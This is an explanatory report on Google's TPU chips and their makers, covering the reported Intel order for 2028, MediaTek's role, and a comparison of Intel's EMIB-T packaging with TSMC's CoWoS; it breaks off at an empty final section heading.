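# Google's Reported Orders with Intel and MediaTek for Future TPUs

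## What is a TPU, and which companies make it?

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for training and running AI models. Google has used TPUs in its own data centres for about a decade. It also rents them to other companies through Google Cloud and has more recently begun letting customers install them in their own data centres. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026) that the business had nearly 100 customers by November 2026. Google owns no chip factory, so other companies fabricate and assemble every TPU, and they also help with the design.

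In June 2026, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported from unnamed sources that Google had booked Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. The same month, supply-chain analysts reported that MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors, is developing an upgraded ninth-generation TPU code-named Triggerfish. Mujtaba reports in *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 "Triggerfish"* that analysts expect the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to keep fabricating the silicon and Intel only to package it. If they are right, the reported Intel order covers only one fairly late stage of production.

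### Training, inference and matrix arithmetic

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Using the model means multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices, over and over. A TPU is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one kind of job, in this case matrix multiplication. Its central component is a matrix multiply unit, which Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes as a "systolic array", a grid of thousands of small arithmetic units. These units pass numbers to one another and add up results as they go, so the chip does not have to return to memory after every step.

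Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) do the same work with a different design. A GPU has thousands of small cores and schedules their work while a program is running. A TPU has a few very large matrix units and follows a schedule set in advance by the compiler, the software that translates a program into chip instructions. According to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, this makes TPUs efficient at dense matrix arithmetic but less suited to irregular workloads.

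During training, the chips run the model on examples, measure how far off its output is, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. A large training run occupies thousands of chips, working in step, for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, when someone sends a question and the chips compute an answer. A language model produces that answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the stored intermediate results for all the earlier ones (the KV cache). This stage of inference therefore tends to be limited by memory speed, whereas training tends to be limited by arithmetic speed, and that accounts for most of the differences between Google's current chips.

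### How a TPU comes together

Google first decides the chip's architecture, which covers the number of matrix units, the amount of memory and the connections to neighbouring chips. Designing, fabricating and deploying an accelerator takes two to three years, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, a 2026 paper by the Google engineers Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues. A TPU meant for volume production in 2028 must therefore be in development well before then, and a reported order for that year is for chips that are not yet available to buy.

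A design partner then turns the architecture into something a factory can make. Much of this work is back-end design, which means placing billions of transistors and routing the wires between them. The partner also contributes its own parts, most importantly the input/output circuits that carry data on and off the chip. According to Peddie's *Ironwood chetyorka*, the American chip company Broadcom makes the architecture manufacturable and provides its own high-speed interfaces, while MediaTek handles input/output modules and coordinates production with TSMC. The division of work can differ from chip to chip. Mujtaba reports that for one ninth-generation TPU, Google is expected to produce the main compute die itself and leave the input/output and back-end design to MediaTek.

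The next step is fabrication, in which TSMC prints the circuits on wafers, round slices of silicon 300 millimetres across. Each wafer yields many separate pieces, called dies. TSMC makes the eighth-generation TPUs on its N3 family of processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. Peddie gives a die size of 700 square millimetres for Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so it could hold at most about 100 dies of that size, and fewer in practice because the round edge wastes space.

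Yield is the share of units that work at the end of a manufacturing step, such as fabrication or packaging. To tolerate some defects, Google gave Ironwood's matrix unit a redundant row, which Jouppi and colleagues compare to the spare rows that memory makers add to improve yield.

TPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies made in other factories by SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. The stacks sit beside the compute die because a short distance allows many fast connections. The compute die also contains SRAM, which is much faster than HBM but holds much less data. StorageReview puts its bandwidth at roughly ten times that of HBM. SRAM takes up a lot of space on the die, since its density has improved more slowly than that of logic circuits. Between 2017 and 2025, the main SRAM on Google's training TPUs grew only fourfold, from 32 to 128 megabytes, while peak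 arithmetic speed at the same precision rose about fiftyfold.

Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory stacks into one chip with very dense connections. The assembly sits on a substrate, a board-like base that connects the dies to the circuit board below. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, places all the dies on a large intermediate layer. Intel's method, EMIB, instead embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate only where dies must connect.

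This stage has become harder as TPUs have grown. The 2017 TPU had two HBM stacks, while Ironwood has eight, plus two compute dies. A single bad joint can ruin a package of otherwise good, expensive parts. If, for illustration, each of those ten parts had a 99 percent chance of being attached correctly, the chance that all ten were would be 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent. Out of 3 million packages started, nearly 300,000 would be wasted.

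Finally, Google puts the chips into servers, mounting four TPUs on each tray. It fills racks with trays and links the racks into a "pod" that works as one machine. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the largest eighth-generation pod has 9,600 chips in 300 racks, which comes to 32 chips a rack. Ordinary processors, called hosts, feed data to the TPUs. Optical switches with tiny moving mirrors connect the racks and let Google route around failed equipment. Ironwood has built-in circuits that check the matrix unit during manufacturing, when the chip arrives in the data centre, and from time to time in service.

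### Broadcom, MediaTek and later partners

Google announced its first TPU, an inference chip, in May 2016, and deployed the first training version a year later. Tom's Hardware describes Broadcom as Google's exclusive partner in TPU development from 2015 until MediaTek joined for the eighth generation.

In March 2025, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that MediaTek would help develop a TPU due to enter production at TSMC in 2026. Google, MediaTek and Broadcom had not commented, according to TechNode, which relayed the report. On October 30, 2026, MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, told investors that initial shipments from the company's first data-centre AI accelerator programme had begun in September, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026). The timing fits the TPU described by The Information.

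Broadcom remains a TPU supplier alongside MediaTek. Its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, discloses a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs. Under a separate agreement, Broadcom will supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. Broadcom's continuing role is one of the best-established facts in this area because the company disclosed it in a legal filing.

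Marvell, another American chip designer, later signed an agreement with Google on July 29, 2026 for products that connect to TPU systems, including inference accelerators and network controllers, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Google expands Marvell partnership for custom AI chips* (2026). AMD may be working on a tenth-generation TPU, but so far this is only a suggestion from analysts, reported in August by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm.

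### The eighth generation: TPU 8t and TPU 8i

On April 22, 2026, Google announced two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat wrote in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google had anticipated rising demand for inference several years earlier and, with the spread of AI agents, decided to make a separate chip for each task. Each chip can do both kinds of work, but is less efficient at the one it wasn't designed for.

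Google had already split the fifth generation into a cheaper v5e and a faster v5p, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). ServeTheHome says Google had roughly alternated between inference and training designs over the years. In 2026, Google released an inference chip and a training chip together, reportedly with a different design partner for each.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), published on Google's behalf, contains most of the specifications below. A petaflop here is a million billion arithmetic operations a second, and FP4 is a fast but imprecise format that uses four bits per number.

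| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Training | Inference |
| Peak compute (FP4) | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops |
| HBM | 216 GB in six stacks | 288 GB in eight stacks |
| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB per second | 8,601 GB per second |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Largest pod | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 active |

TPU 8i, the inference chip, is slower at arithmetic than TPU 8t but has more of every kind of memory. For each petaflop of compute, TPU 8i can read about 850 gigabytes a second from HBM, compared with about 520 for TPU 8t. Its tripled SRAM also helps supply data faster by keeping more of the KV cache on the die. TPU 8t keeps the older grid-like network layout, in which a message may need 16 hops to reach the farthest chip in a 1,024-chip group. TPU 8i's layout reduces this to seven.

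TPU 8i also has a separate input/output die, which handles some of the coordination between chips. This die is one more part to package, and reports say MediaTek contributes to this area of the design.

A single TPU 8t or TPU 8i is less powerful than Nvidia's best chip. Tom's Hardware lists 12.6 petaflops for TPU 8t and 35 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin R200, nearly three times as much. It also cites an outside analysis that Google chose slower memory to raise yield and lower the cost per chip. Google's own claims are about performance per dollar: up to 2.7 times as much as Ironwood in training for TPU 8t, and up to 80 percent more in inference for TPU 8i. If Google is optimising for cost per chip, a cheaper design partner or package matters a good deal to it.

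Google added two more systems on November 9, 2026. TPU 8i Max has twice the compute and SRAM of TPU 8i. TPU 8tx is for inference on confidential data and builds on the TPU 8t architecture, but with AMD host processors, according to Dotson (2026) in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*. At the time, Google Cloud still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon".

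### Code names, and how they go wrong

Google's launch posts for the eighth generation don't include code names or design partners. Those details come from the press and analysts, so the last two columns of this table are less certain than the first two.

| Generation | Google's name | Reported code name | Reported design partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to sixth | TPU v1 to Trillium | – | Broadcom |
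| Seventh | Ironwood | – | Broadcom (some reports add MediaTek) |
| Eighth | TPU 8t | Sunfish | Broadcom |
| Eighth | TPU 8i | Zebrafish | MediaTek |
| Ninth | None yet | Humufish, earlier v8e | MediaTek |
| Ninth, upgraded | None yet | Triggerfish | MediaTek |

Chip names vary between reports, so readers can easily count one chip twice. The main example is Humufish, which earlier reports called v8e, as though it belonged to the eighth generation. Some reports also give the name Zebrafish to the wrong chip.

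MediaTek's first TPU is also hard to identify, but TPU 8i matches the dates better than Ironwood, the seventh generation. Ironwood has been generally available since late 2025, and MediaTek's first data-centre accelerator did not ship until September 2026. In 2025, however, AleksandarK, in *Google Teams up with MediaTek for Next-Generation TPU v7 Design*, took MediaTek's first TPU to be the seventh generation, and Peddie identified it with Ironwood. The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* also describes MediaTek as starting with input/output modules on Ironwood.

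The companies' statements do not always identify the chip they refer to. According to *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026), MediaTek told investors that it still expects to start volume production of a second-generation chip for its "major customer" in early 2028. Identifying this chip as Humufish or Triggerfish is an inference, even if a reasonable one.

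## What did the June 2026 reports say, and what has been confirmed?

MediaTek has confirmed that it uses Intel's EMIB-T for its AI chips, the newer version of EMIB in which the silicon bridges also carry power up to the dies. But the figure of more than 3 million TPUs comes from four unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

### Hints before the report

In April 2026, the press reported that Google and Amazon were in active talks with Intel about their custom AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*. On MediaTek's quarterly earnings call on April 30, Goldman Sachs analyst Bruce Lu said the company seemed to have picked an unusual packaging method for its next AI chip, and asked whether it had a backup plan. Chief executive Rick Tsai declined to discuss any customer's technology, but said MediaTek was investing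 in "two packaging solutions" and that the second had "very good merit", according to the company's transcript (MediaTek, 2026). Chief financial officer David Ku later named TSMC's CoWoS but not the alternative.

Tsai also came close to identifying the customer on that call. Sunny Lin of UBS referred to products the customer had released "last week" and guessed that MediaTek was working on the one for training. Google had announced TPU 8t and TPU 8i eight days earlier. Tsai replied that there were two chips, that both could do the job, and that "whether it's a T or I" was secondary. He did not name Google, but the exchange makes little sense if the customer was anyone else. Lin's guess conflicts with the press reports that MediaTek is working on the inference chip, and Tsai didn't say which was right.

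A month later, on May 29, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that EMIB was under consideration for the chips MediaTek is designing for Google. The same day, MediaTek's senior vice president Vince Hu told reporters that the company supports both CoWoS and EMIB and lets customers choose. MediaTek would not comment on whether it might use EMIB for Google, which it had not publicly identified as a customer for custom chips.

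In early June, Zafar's *MediaTek Says Intel & TSMC Are Crucial Partners For Packaging* initially reported a stronger claim, that MediaTek had told a Goldman Sachs conference its next-generation programme would use only EMIB-T. The design would go to the factory in late 2026, with mass production a year later. MediaTek then contacted the outlet and denied the report, saying that it works closely with TSMC on packaging and has added Intel as a supplier so that it can offer both. The denial clearly applies to the claim that MediaTek would use EMIB-T exclusively, but it doesn't rule out EMIB-T for a particular chip.

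### The Information's report of June 8

The Information reported that Google had placed an order with Intel for more than three million TPUs in 2028, according to Rooprai and Sophia at Reuters. It cited people with direct knowledge of the discussions, and The Next Web's *Google orders chips from Intel and Nvidia is testing its tech* puts their number at four. Google had reportedly tested Intel's packaging for months beforehand. Intel declined to comment, Google's parent company Alphabet did not immediately respond, and Reuters could not verify the report.

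Four people with direct knowledge is fairly strong sourcing for a story of this kind. It is still unclear how binding the order is. The Next Web calls it a firm order, while Rooprai and Sophia write of a "potential order" later in their article. A company that "orders" chips two years ahead may have signed a purchase contract, paid to reserve factory capacity, or only given a forecast that it can revise. The press accounts mention no price, deposit or cancellation terms, and they don't specify which TPU Google ordered.

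Some details shifted as outlets passed the story on. TrendForce's *Intel Foundry Gains Momentum as Google Reportedly Orders 3M TPUs* (2026) gives the quantity at one point as 3 million "through 2028", which could include chips delivered in 2027. It also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of over 6 million TPUs for 2027 and 2028 combined, and concludes that Intel would handle about half of Google's 2028 output. That doesn't follow. Three million is half of the two-year total, and if Google split production evenly between the years it would be all of 2028. (Later estimates of Google's output are much higher anyway.)

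### Does Intel manufacture the TPUs or package them?

The reports describe Intel's role differently. Reuters, The Next Web and Quartz wrote that Intel would "manufacture" the TPUs, and TrendForce called the deal a "foundry order" (a foundry fabricates chips for other companies). These terms suggest that Intel will fabricate the chips as well as package them, but Tom's Hardware described the order as one for packaging. The Next Web and Quartz also said that packaging is Intel's more immediate opportunity, because its most advanced chipmaking still trails TSMC's.

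The packaging reading is much better supported. Google reportedly tested Intel's packaging for months, and the analysts Mujtaba cites in the article on Triggerfish expect TSMC to keep making the silicon. Some on-the-record evidence also supports this reading. When a Bank of America analyst asked in April how MediaTek would divide its scarce advanced wafers between custom chips and its other products, Tsai answered that for such wafers, "let's just say TSMC".

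Tsai's answer, though, covers only the wafers that MediaTek buys. Google is expected to take charge of the main compute die itself for at least one ninth-generation TPU, so the answer doesn't strictly establish who makes that die. Still, the June reports mention 18A, Intel's most advanced fabrication process, only as something Intel uses for its own products or Nvidia is testing. None of them says that Google plans to use it. The confusion may have started because The Information covered Nvidia's trial of a fabrication process and Google's order in the same article.

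The distinction affects how much Google would still depend on TSMC. Ironwood has two compute dies, and a wafer holds at most about 100 dies of that size. If the 2028 TPUs were similar, 3 million of them would need at least 60,000 wafers. TSMC would first have to make all of those wafers if Intel were only packaging the chips. Tom's Hardware describes TSMC's leading-edge wafer lines and its CoWoS packaging lines as full, so Intel would relieve only the packaging shortage.

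An order for fabrication would mean that Google, a very demanding customer, had judged Intel's transistors good enough for its main AI chip. A packaging order would reflect Google's judgement of Intel's bridges, substrates and assembly, and would be almost no evidence about the 18A process. Intel would also earn far less per TPU from packaging alone than from making the silicon as well.

### Triggerfish, Humufish and the July reports

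Around June 22, Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Asian electronics suppliers, and the research firm FundaAI published notes describing Triggerfish, the upgraded ninth-generation TPU. Their claims are separate from those in The Information's article two weeks earlier. The accounts of the Intel order don't say that the 3 million chips are Triggerfish.

Humufish, the base version, is the chip that analysts connect most directly with Intel. TrendForce's June article cites Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, who expected Humufish, then called v8e, to arrive in the second half of 2027 and probably to use EMIB. On July 15, Shilov (2026), in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*, wrote that Google had reportedly chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L, a recent form of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. That would be a change for Google, which has used CoWoS since the third-generation TPU and CoWoS-L for the seventh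 and eighth generations, according to TechNews' *Google TPU 傳放棄台積電 CoWoS 轉向英特爾 EMIB-T，以分散風險與降低成本* (2026).

Two other items from July give background but are not about the order itself. On July 1, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a roundup of a major packaging conference where Intel, TSMC, Marvell and others presented new methods. *Intel takes aim at TSMC's CoWoS lead with EMIB-T* (Wang, 2026) summarises the roundup as describing an industry whose packages are starting to reach their limits. Conference papers are much better evidence of what a company can build than of who has bought it.

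On July 16, TSMC's chairman C.C. Wei addressed speculation that Intel and Samsung would pick up work that TSMC had no room for. TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel’s EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) reports that Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and that the company welcomed "additional flexibility in the market". TSMC has therefore confirmed the shortage itself, despite having the most reason to play it down. Wei's quoted words don't mention EMIB, although the headline says TSMC welcomes it.

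### MediaTek's earnings call of July 31

Press reports treat this call as MediaTek's confirmation of the Intel partnership. TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm* (2026), relying on Taiwan's Economic Daily News, says Tsai confirmed for the first time that MediaTek is using Intel's EMIB-T for its AI chip programme. It says this officially ended months of speculation about Google's next TPU.

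Tsai was more guarded in his prepared remarks (MediaTek, 2026). He said MediaTek had built its first AI accelerator with "a major US CSP [cloud service provider] customer" and that a second was on track for high-volume production in 2028, thanks to work with "our advanced packaging partner". Several paragraphs later, he said MediaTek develops very large chips "using CoWoS and EMIB-T technologies". He did not identify Google as the customer or Intel as the packaging partner, or say which of the two technologies the second chip uses. He also did not mention Humufish or Triggerfish.

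In the question-and-answer session, MediaTek said that the Intel EMIB process it uses had already reached a very good yield, according to *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp* (Liu, 2026). Sina's *联发科：第二款AI ASIC有望后年量产，英特尔EMIB进展良好* (2026) adds that MediaTek agreed when an analyst suggested EMIB was progressing steadily towards production in 2028. The second accelerator is due in volume the same year. Together, these statements make it very likely that the second chip is the one using EMIB-T.

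In May, Hu had said only that MediaTek supported EMIB and that customers could choose it. By the end of July, MediaTek was using the technology and reporting on its yield, but it still had not said how many chips Intel would package. Identifying the customer as Google is also an inference, though a strong one. The Information had reported in 2025 that MediaTek was helping with a TPU, Reuters' two sources connected MediaTek's Google chips with EMIB, and Tsai's answer about the "T or I" fits Google's product names.

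### Statements since July

Eastmoney's *Wedbush：联发科EMIB良率评论“完全证实”谷歌TPU转单英特尔封装* (2026) quotes analysts at Wedbush, an American investment firm, as saying that MediaTek's comment on yield further validated Intel's progress in packaging and might mean a TPU order from Google was close. The timing is slightly odd, since they said this in August and Google had reportedly placed the order by June. Wedbush may have meant a public announcement, or it may not have regarded the June order as final.

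Later that month, Liu (2026) wrote in *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* that Google's TPU "was confirmed" to adopt EMIB. MediaTek's July statements support most of that claim, but MediaTek didn't name the customer.

Liu reports that on MediaTek's October 30 call, Tsai and Ku responded to rumours about EMIB yields and a delay to the second chip, and reaffirmed its early 2028 start. They also said that a second customer would begin contributing revenue in 2028. From then on, statements about "MediaTek's AI chips" may not refer to TPUs, and the company's sales figures will be harder to use as evidence about Google.

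At a briefing on December 4, Intel said it had started the first batches of a large EMIB-T package, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). This is evidence that Intel is producing such packages, but not that they are for Google. *Google e MediaTek, packaging chip IA tra TSMC e EMIB T* (Violante, 2026) also reported in December that Google and MediaTek were considering TSMC's packaging without giving up EMIB-T.

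### The status of each claim

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Amazon were in talks with Intel in April | Press reports cited by Tom's Hardware | Press report, original source not given |
| MediaTek's Google chips might use EMIB | Two people cited by Lee | Unnamed sources |
| MediaTek supports both CoWoS and EMIB | Vince Hu of MediaTek | On the record |
| Google ordered more than 3 million TPUs from Intel for 2028 | Four people cited by The Information | Unnamed sources; Intel declined to comment |
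| TSMC will make the dies and Intel will only package them | Analysts cited by Mujtaba; Tom's Hardware | Analysts' view, with partial support from Tsai's remark about TSMC wafers |
| MediaTek is developing Triggerfish | Ming-Chi Kuo and FundaAI | Analysts' reports |
| Humufish will use EMIB or EMIB-T | Jeff Pu; Shilov | Analyst's expectation and press report |
| TSMC's packaging shortage is limiting its customers' growth | C.C. Wei of TSMC | On the record |
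| MediaTek uses EMIB-T for AI chips | Rick Tsai of MediaTek | On the record |
| MediaTek's second AI chip will reach volume production in 2028 | Rick Tsai of MediaTek | On the record, as a forecast |
| The customer for that chip is Google | Press and analysts | Strong inference; Tsai did not name the customer on July 31 |

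## How does Intel's packaging differ from TSMC's?

TSMC's CoWoS and Intel's EMIB differ mainly in where they put the fine wiring between dies. CoWoS puts it in an interposer, a large layer under all the dies, while EMIB puts it in small bridges inside the substrate.

Both methods provide the dense wiring needed to connect a compute die to high-bandwidth memory. A single stack of HBM4 has 2,048 data connections, and the wires in an ordinary substrate are too wide and too far apart to carry that many from the edge of the die. Silicon can hold much finer wires, but large pieces of it are expensive. TSMC's newer version, CoWoS-L, uses small silicon bridges as EMIB does, so it is closer to EMIB than the older CoWoS-S is. EMIB-T would reportedly replace CoWoS-L in Google's TPUs.

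### How TSMC builds a CoWoS package

CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which is also the order of assembly. TSMC engineers Hu, Liang and colleagues describe both versions in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, which they presented at a packaging conference in 2023.

In CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. TSMC makes vertical copper connections (through-silicon vias, or TSVs) through a silicon wafer and adds several layers of fine horizontal wiring. It then bonds tested compute dies and HBM stacks side by side on top, using solder bumps 30 to 60 micrometres apart. Next, it cuts the wafer into modules, each with its own set of dies, and mounts each module on a substrate. Signals between dies run through the interposer's horizontal wiring, and power comes up from the substrate through the TSVs.

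Factories print this interposer's wiring by shining light through a patterned mask, or reticle, which limits the interposer's size. One exposure covers at most about 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, according to Futurum Group's *Packaging the AI Frontier* (2026), though TSMC's engineers count a reticle as about 830 square millimetres. A single die has to fit within that area, but an interposer is bigger because it has to hold several dies.

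TSMC makes larger interposers by "stitching", which means printing neighbouring areas with different masks and lining up the wires where they meet. With four masks, it reached about 2,500 square millimetres, or three reticles. Beyond that, according to Hu and colleagues, the extra exposures slow production badly and errors at the boundaries become hard to control. The current limit for CoWoS-S is 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres, according to TSMC's *CoWoS* product page.

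Large interposers are also more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin the whole piece. If, for example, 95 percent of reticle-sized areas had no serious defect, an interposer of 3.3 reticles would have an 84 percent chance of working, and one of 5.5 reticles would have a 75 percent chance.

CoWoS-L avoids the single large piece of silicon. TSMC makes small silicon bridges, tests them, and builds an interposer around the good ones:

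1. It forms copper pillars on a temporary carrier wafer and places the bridges among them.
2. It fills the gaps with a moulding compound and polishes the surface flat.
3. It adds a redistribution layer (RDL), a sheet of copper wiring that extends across the whole interposer.
4. It bonds the compute dies and HBM stacks on top.
5. It adds another RDL and solder bumps underneath, cuts the wafer into modules and mounts each module on a substrate.

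The bridges carry the dense traffic between neighbouring dies, on wires as narrow as 0.8 micrometres. The RDLs carry longer, less crowded connections, and the copper pillars run directly up from the substrate to the dies. Hu and colleagues tested a package with three logic dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges. After 1,500 cycles between −40 and 125 degrees Celsius, its electrical resistance had not changed significantly.

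CoWoS-L, the version Google reportedly uses now, needs no stitching, which weakens a common argument for EMIB. SemiAnalysis argued in July that EMIB's main advantage was its freedom from the reticle limit. That is an advantage over CoWoS-S, but Shilov objects that TSMC invented CoWoS-L to escape the same limit.

### How Intel builds an EMIB package

With EMIB, most of the unusual work goes into the substrate. According to Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025), the remaining assembly follows the standard process for chip packages. The steps are roughly these:

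1. Intel makes the bridges on a silicon wafer and cuts them apart.
2. The substrate manufacturer takes a large rectangular panel of organic material, makes cavities in it and glues a bridge into each one.
3. The manufacturer adds more layers of insulation and copper, which bury the bridges, and cuts the panel into individual substrates.
4. Intel attaches the compute dies and HBM stacks, positioning their edges over the bridges.

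The solder bumps under each die are close together above a bridge and further apart elsewhere, so only the edges of a die need the finest and most difficult connections. Engineers can also design each bridge for the amount of data its link has to carry.

CoWoS-L and EMIB both use silicon only where dies need dense connections. TSMC builds a separate interposer around its bridges and then attaches it to a substrate, while Intel puts the bridges in the substrate itself. 권 (2026) notes in *AI 반도체 패키징 난이도↑...인텔 EMIB· TSMC CoWoS 경쟁 재점화* that this saves Intel some steps, which could lower costs and improve yield in large packages. But putting the bridges in the substrate also makes it much harder to manufacture.

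EMIB-T follows the same sequence with a more complicated bridge. An ordinary EMIB bridge has only horizontal wiring. The "T" stands for the TSVs that Intel adds to carry power, so an EMIB-T bridge has to connect electrically to the substrate below it as well as to the dies above.

Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) report in SemiAnalysis's *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* that Intel showed a cross-section with ten metal layers, four of them for signals, at a major packaging conference in 2026. According to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装*, SemiAnalysis has also warned that these bridges are harder to mass-produce than ordinary ones.

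### How much of a wafer each method uses

Wafers are round and interposers are rectangular, so part of every wafer is wasted. The largest CoWoS packages now in production measure 5.5 reticles, or about 4,720 square millimetres, according to TSMC (2026). That is equivalent to a square about 69 millimetres on each side.

A 300-millimetre wafer holds nine of these squares in a three-by-three grid. The grid measures 206 millimetres on each side and 291 from corner to corner, so it only just fits, and it covers 60 percent of the wafer. Staggered rows of three, four and three squares would fit ten and cover 67 percent, but the squares would be harder to cut apart.

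Bridges waste much less of the wafer. Ahmad and colleagues describe an Intel test bridge measuring 3 by 18 millimetres. Ignoring the width of the saw cuts, roughly 1,200 bridges of that size would fit on a wafer and cover a little over 90 percent of it.

These results are close to Intel's own figures. In *Intel Foundry’s Advanced Packaging Innovations Lead the Industry*, Mark Gardner, who runs Intel's packaging and test business, puts wafer use at about 90 percent for EMIB-T bridges and as low as 60 percent for large interposers. He has an interest in the comparison, but the geometry supports it. His 60 percent applies to packages of more than eight reticles. A square of exactly eight reticles is 83 millimetres wide, and six of them in a grid would cover 58 percent of a wafer.

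The percentages leave out most of the difference, because a package needs far less bridge area than interposer area. Intel said at its December briefing that a package 80 millimetres square uses 12 bridges (권, 2026, *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*). If all 12 were the size of the test bridge, one wafer of bridges would supply about 100 packages, while one wafer of interposers would supply nine or ten. Before any losses, 3 million chips would need around 30,000 wafers of bridges or at least 300,000 wafers of interposers. Real bridges vary in size, so the tenfold gap is a rough estimate.

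Two qualifications work in TSMC's favour. A 5.5-reticle interposer is too big for CoWoS-S, so TSMC isn't throwing away a third of a silicon wafer each time. Most of a CoWoS-L interposer is moulding compound and copper, and its silicon bridges fit together on a wafer as efficiently as Intel's do. What TSMC loses is space on its carrier wafers, along with time on the machines that process them. (That is still a real cost while CoWoS capacity is short.)

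A full-size interposer does not need to be as large as the package, though Gardner also writes that it "must match the total package footprint". The interposer in TSMC's test package measured 43 by 58 millimetres and covered less than half of its 70 by 76 millimetre substrate.

EMIB also loses some area, on its rectangular substrate panels. Ahmad and colleagues mention an Intel panel of 510 by 515 millimetres. It would hold 36 packages 80 millimetres wide or 16 packages 120 millimetres wide, either way using about 88 percent of the panel. Larger packages therefore needn't waste more of the panel, but Intel gets fewer from each panel, and every faulty substrate costs more.

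### Why HBM4 needs power through the bridge

Every wire has resistance, so voltage drops on the way to a circuit. The drop equals the current multiplied by the resistance of the path. If the drop is too large, the circuit may switch too slowly or produce errors.

In ordinary EMIB, power rises easily through the substrate except where there is a bridge, because the bridge has no vertical connections to carry it. To reach the circuits above the bridge, power has to come up beside it and then spread sideways, which is a longer path with more resistance. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details new advanced packaging breakthroughs* describes this path as "cantilevered", since it reaches over the bridge from one side.

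The circuits above the bridges include those that communicate with HBM. HBM4 has twice as many pins as HBM3 and needs additional power lines, which take up space that signals could use. Demand for power therefore rises where ordinary EMIB supplies it worst. According to Tom's Hardware, this weak supply was acceptable in Intel's earlier server processors and its Ponte Vecchio accelerator, but not in accelerators with HBM4.

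The vertical connections in EMIB-T carry power by a short route, straight up through the bridge. Intel reported at the 2026 conference that these connections reduce the steady voltage drop by 68 to 80 percent. For example, a circuit that lost 50 millivolts with an ordinary bridge would lose only 10 to 16 millivolts with EMIB-T.

Intel also builds capacitors into the bridge because a chip's demand for current changes very quickly. The capacitors store a little charge close to the circuits and release it during sudden peaks. Intel reported that they reduce the power network's impedance, its resistance to rapidly changing current, by more than 82 percent compared with an EMIB-T package without them.

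All of these figures compare one Intel bridge with another. They explain why a chip with HBM4 would need EMIB-T rather than ordinary EMIB, but they are not evidence that EMIB-T is better than CoWoS-L, which already has vertical connections and capacitors. Shilov says better power delivery may be a reason for Google's reported switch, but that nobody outside the companies knows how EMIB-T and CoWoS-L would compare in Humufish.

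Intel writes that the vertical connections also make it possible to convert designs from other packaging technologies, which helps a company that is changing suppliers. A die designed for an interposer can receive power from below almost anywhere, including at its edges, but with ordinary EMIB, engineers would have to plan around the areas above the bridges.

### Memory speed and finer connections

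Intel also presented a simulation of EMIB-T connecting to HBM4E, the faster successor to HBM4, at 12 gigabits a second per pin. Over 2,048 pins, that would be about 3.1 terabytes a second for each stack, nearly three times the roughly 1.1 terabytes a second that TPU 8i gets from each of its eight stacks.

At such speeds, each bit lasts only about 83 trillionths of a second. Electrical interference blurs the start and end of that period, and engineers measure how much of the period remains clear enough to read. In Intel's simulation, 67 percent did, rising to about 72.5 percent with a simple correction circuit in the receiver. The share stayed above 60 percent at up to 16 gigabits a second, although Intel also assumed slightly improved electrical contacts. The results are promising, but a simulation can't establish how a finished package will behave.

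Intel tested finer connections on real hardware. The bumps in its Granite Rapids server processors are 45 micrometres apart. Intel has now validated a spacing of about 35 micrometres on a package with two reticles' worth of silicon. This spacing fits 65 percent more connections into the same area. Intel is extending the work to 4.5 reticles and aims to certify that size by the end of 2026. It has also built a test package with a spacing of 25 micrometres. Ahmad and colleagues expect further progress to be slower, because each bump would contain so little solder that short circuits and broken joints would become much more likely.

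### How large the packages can get

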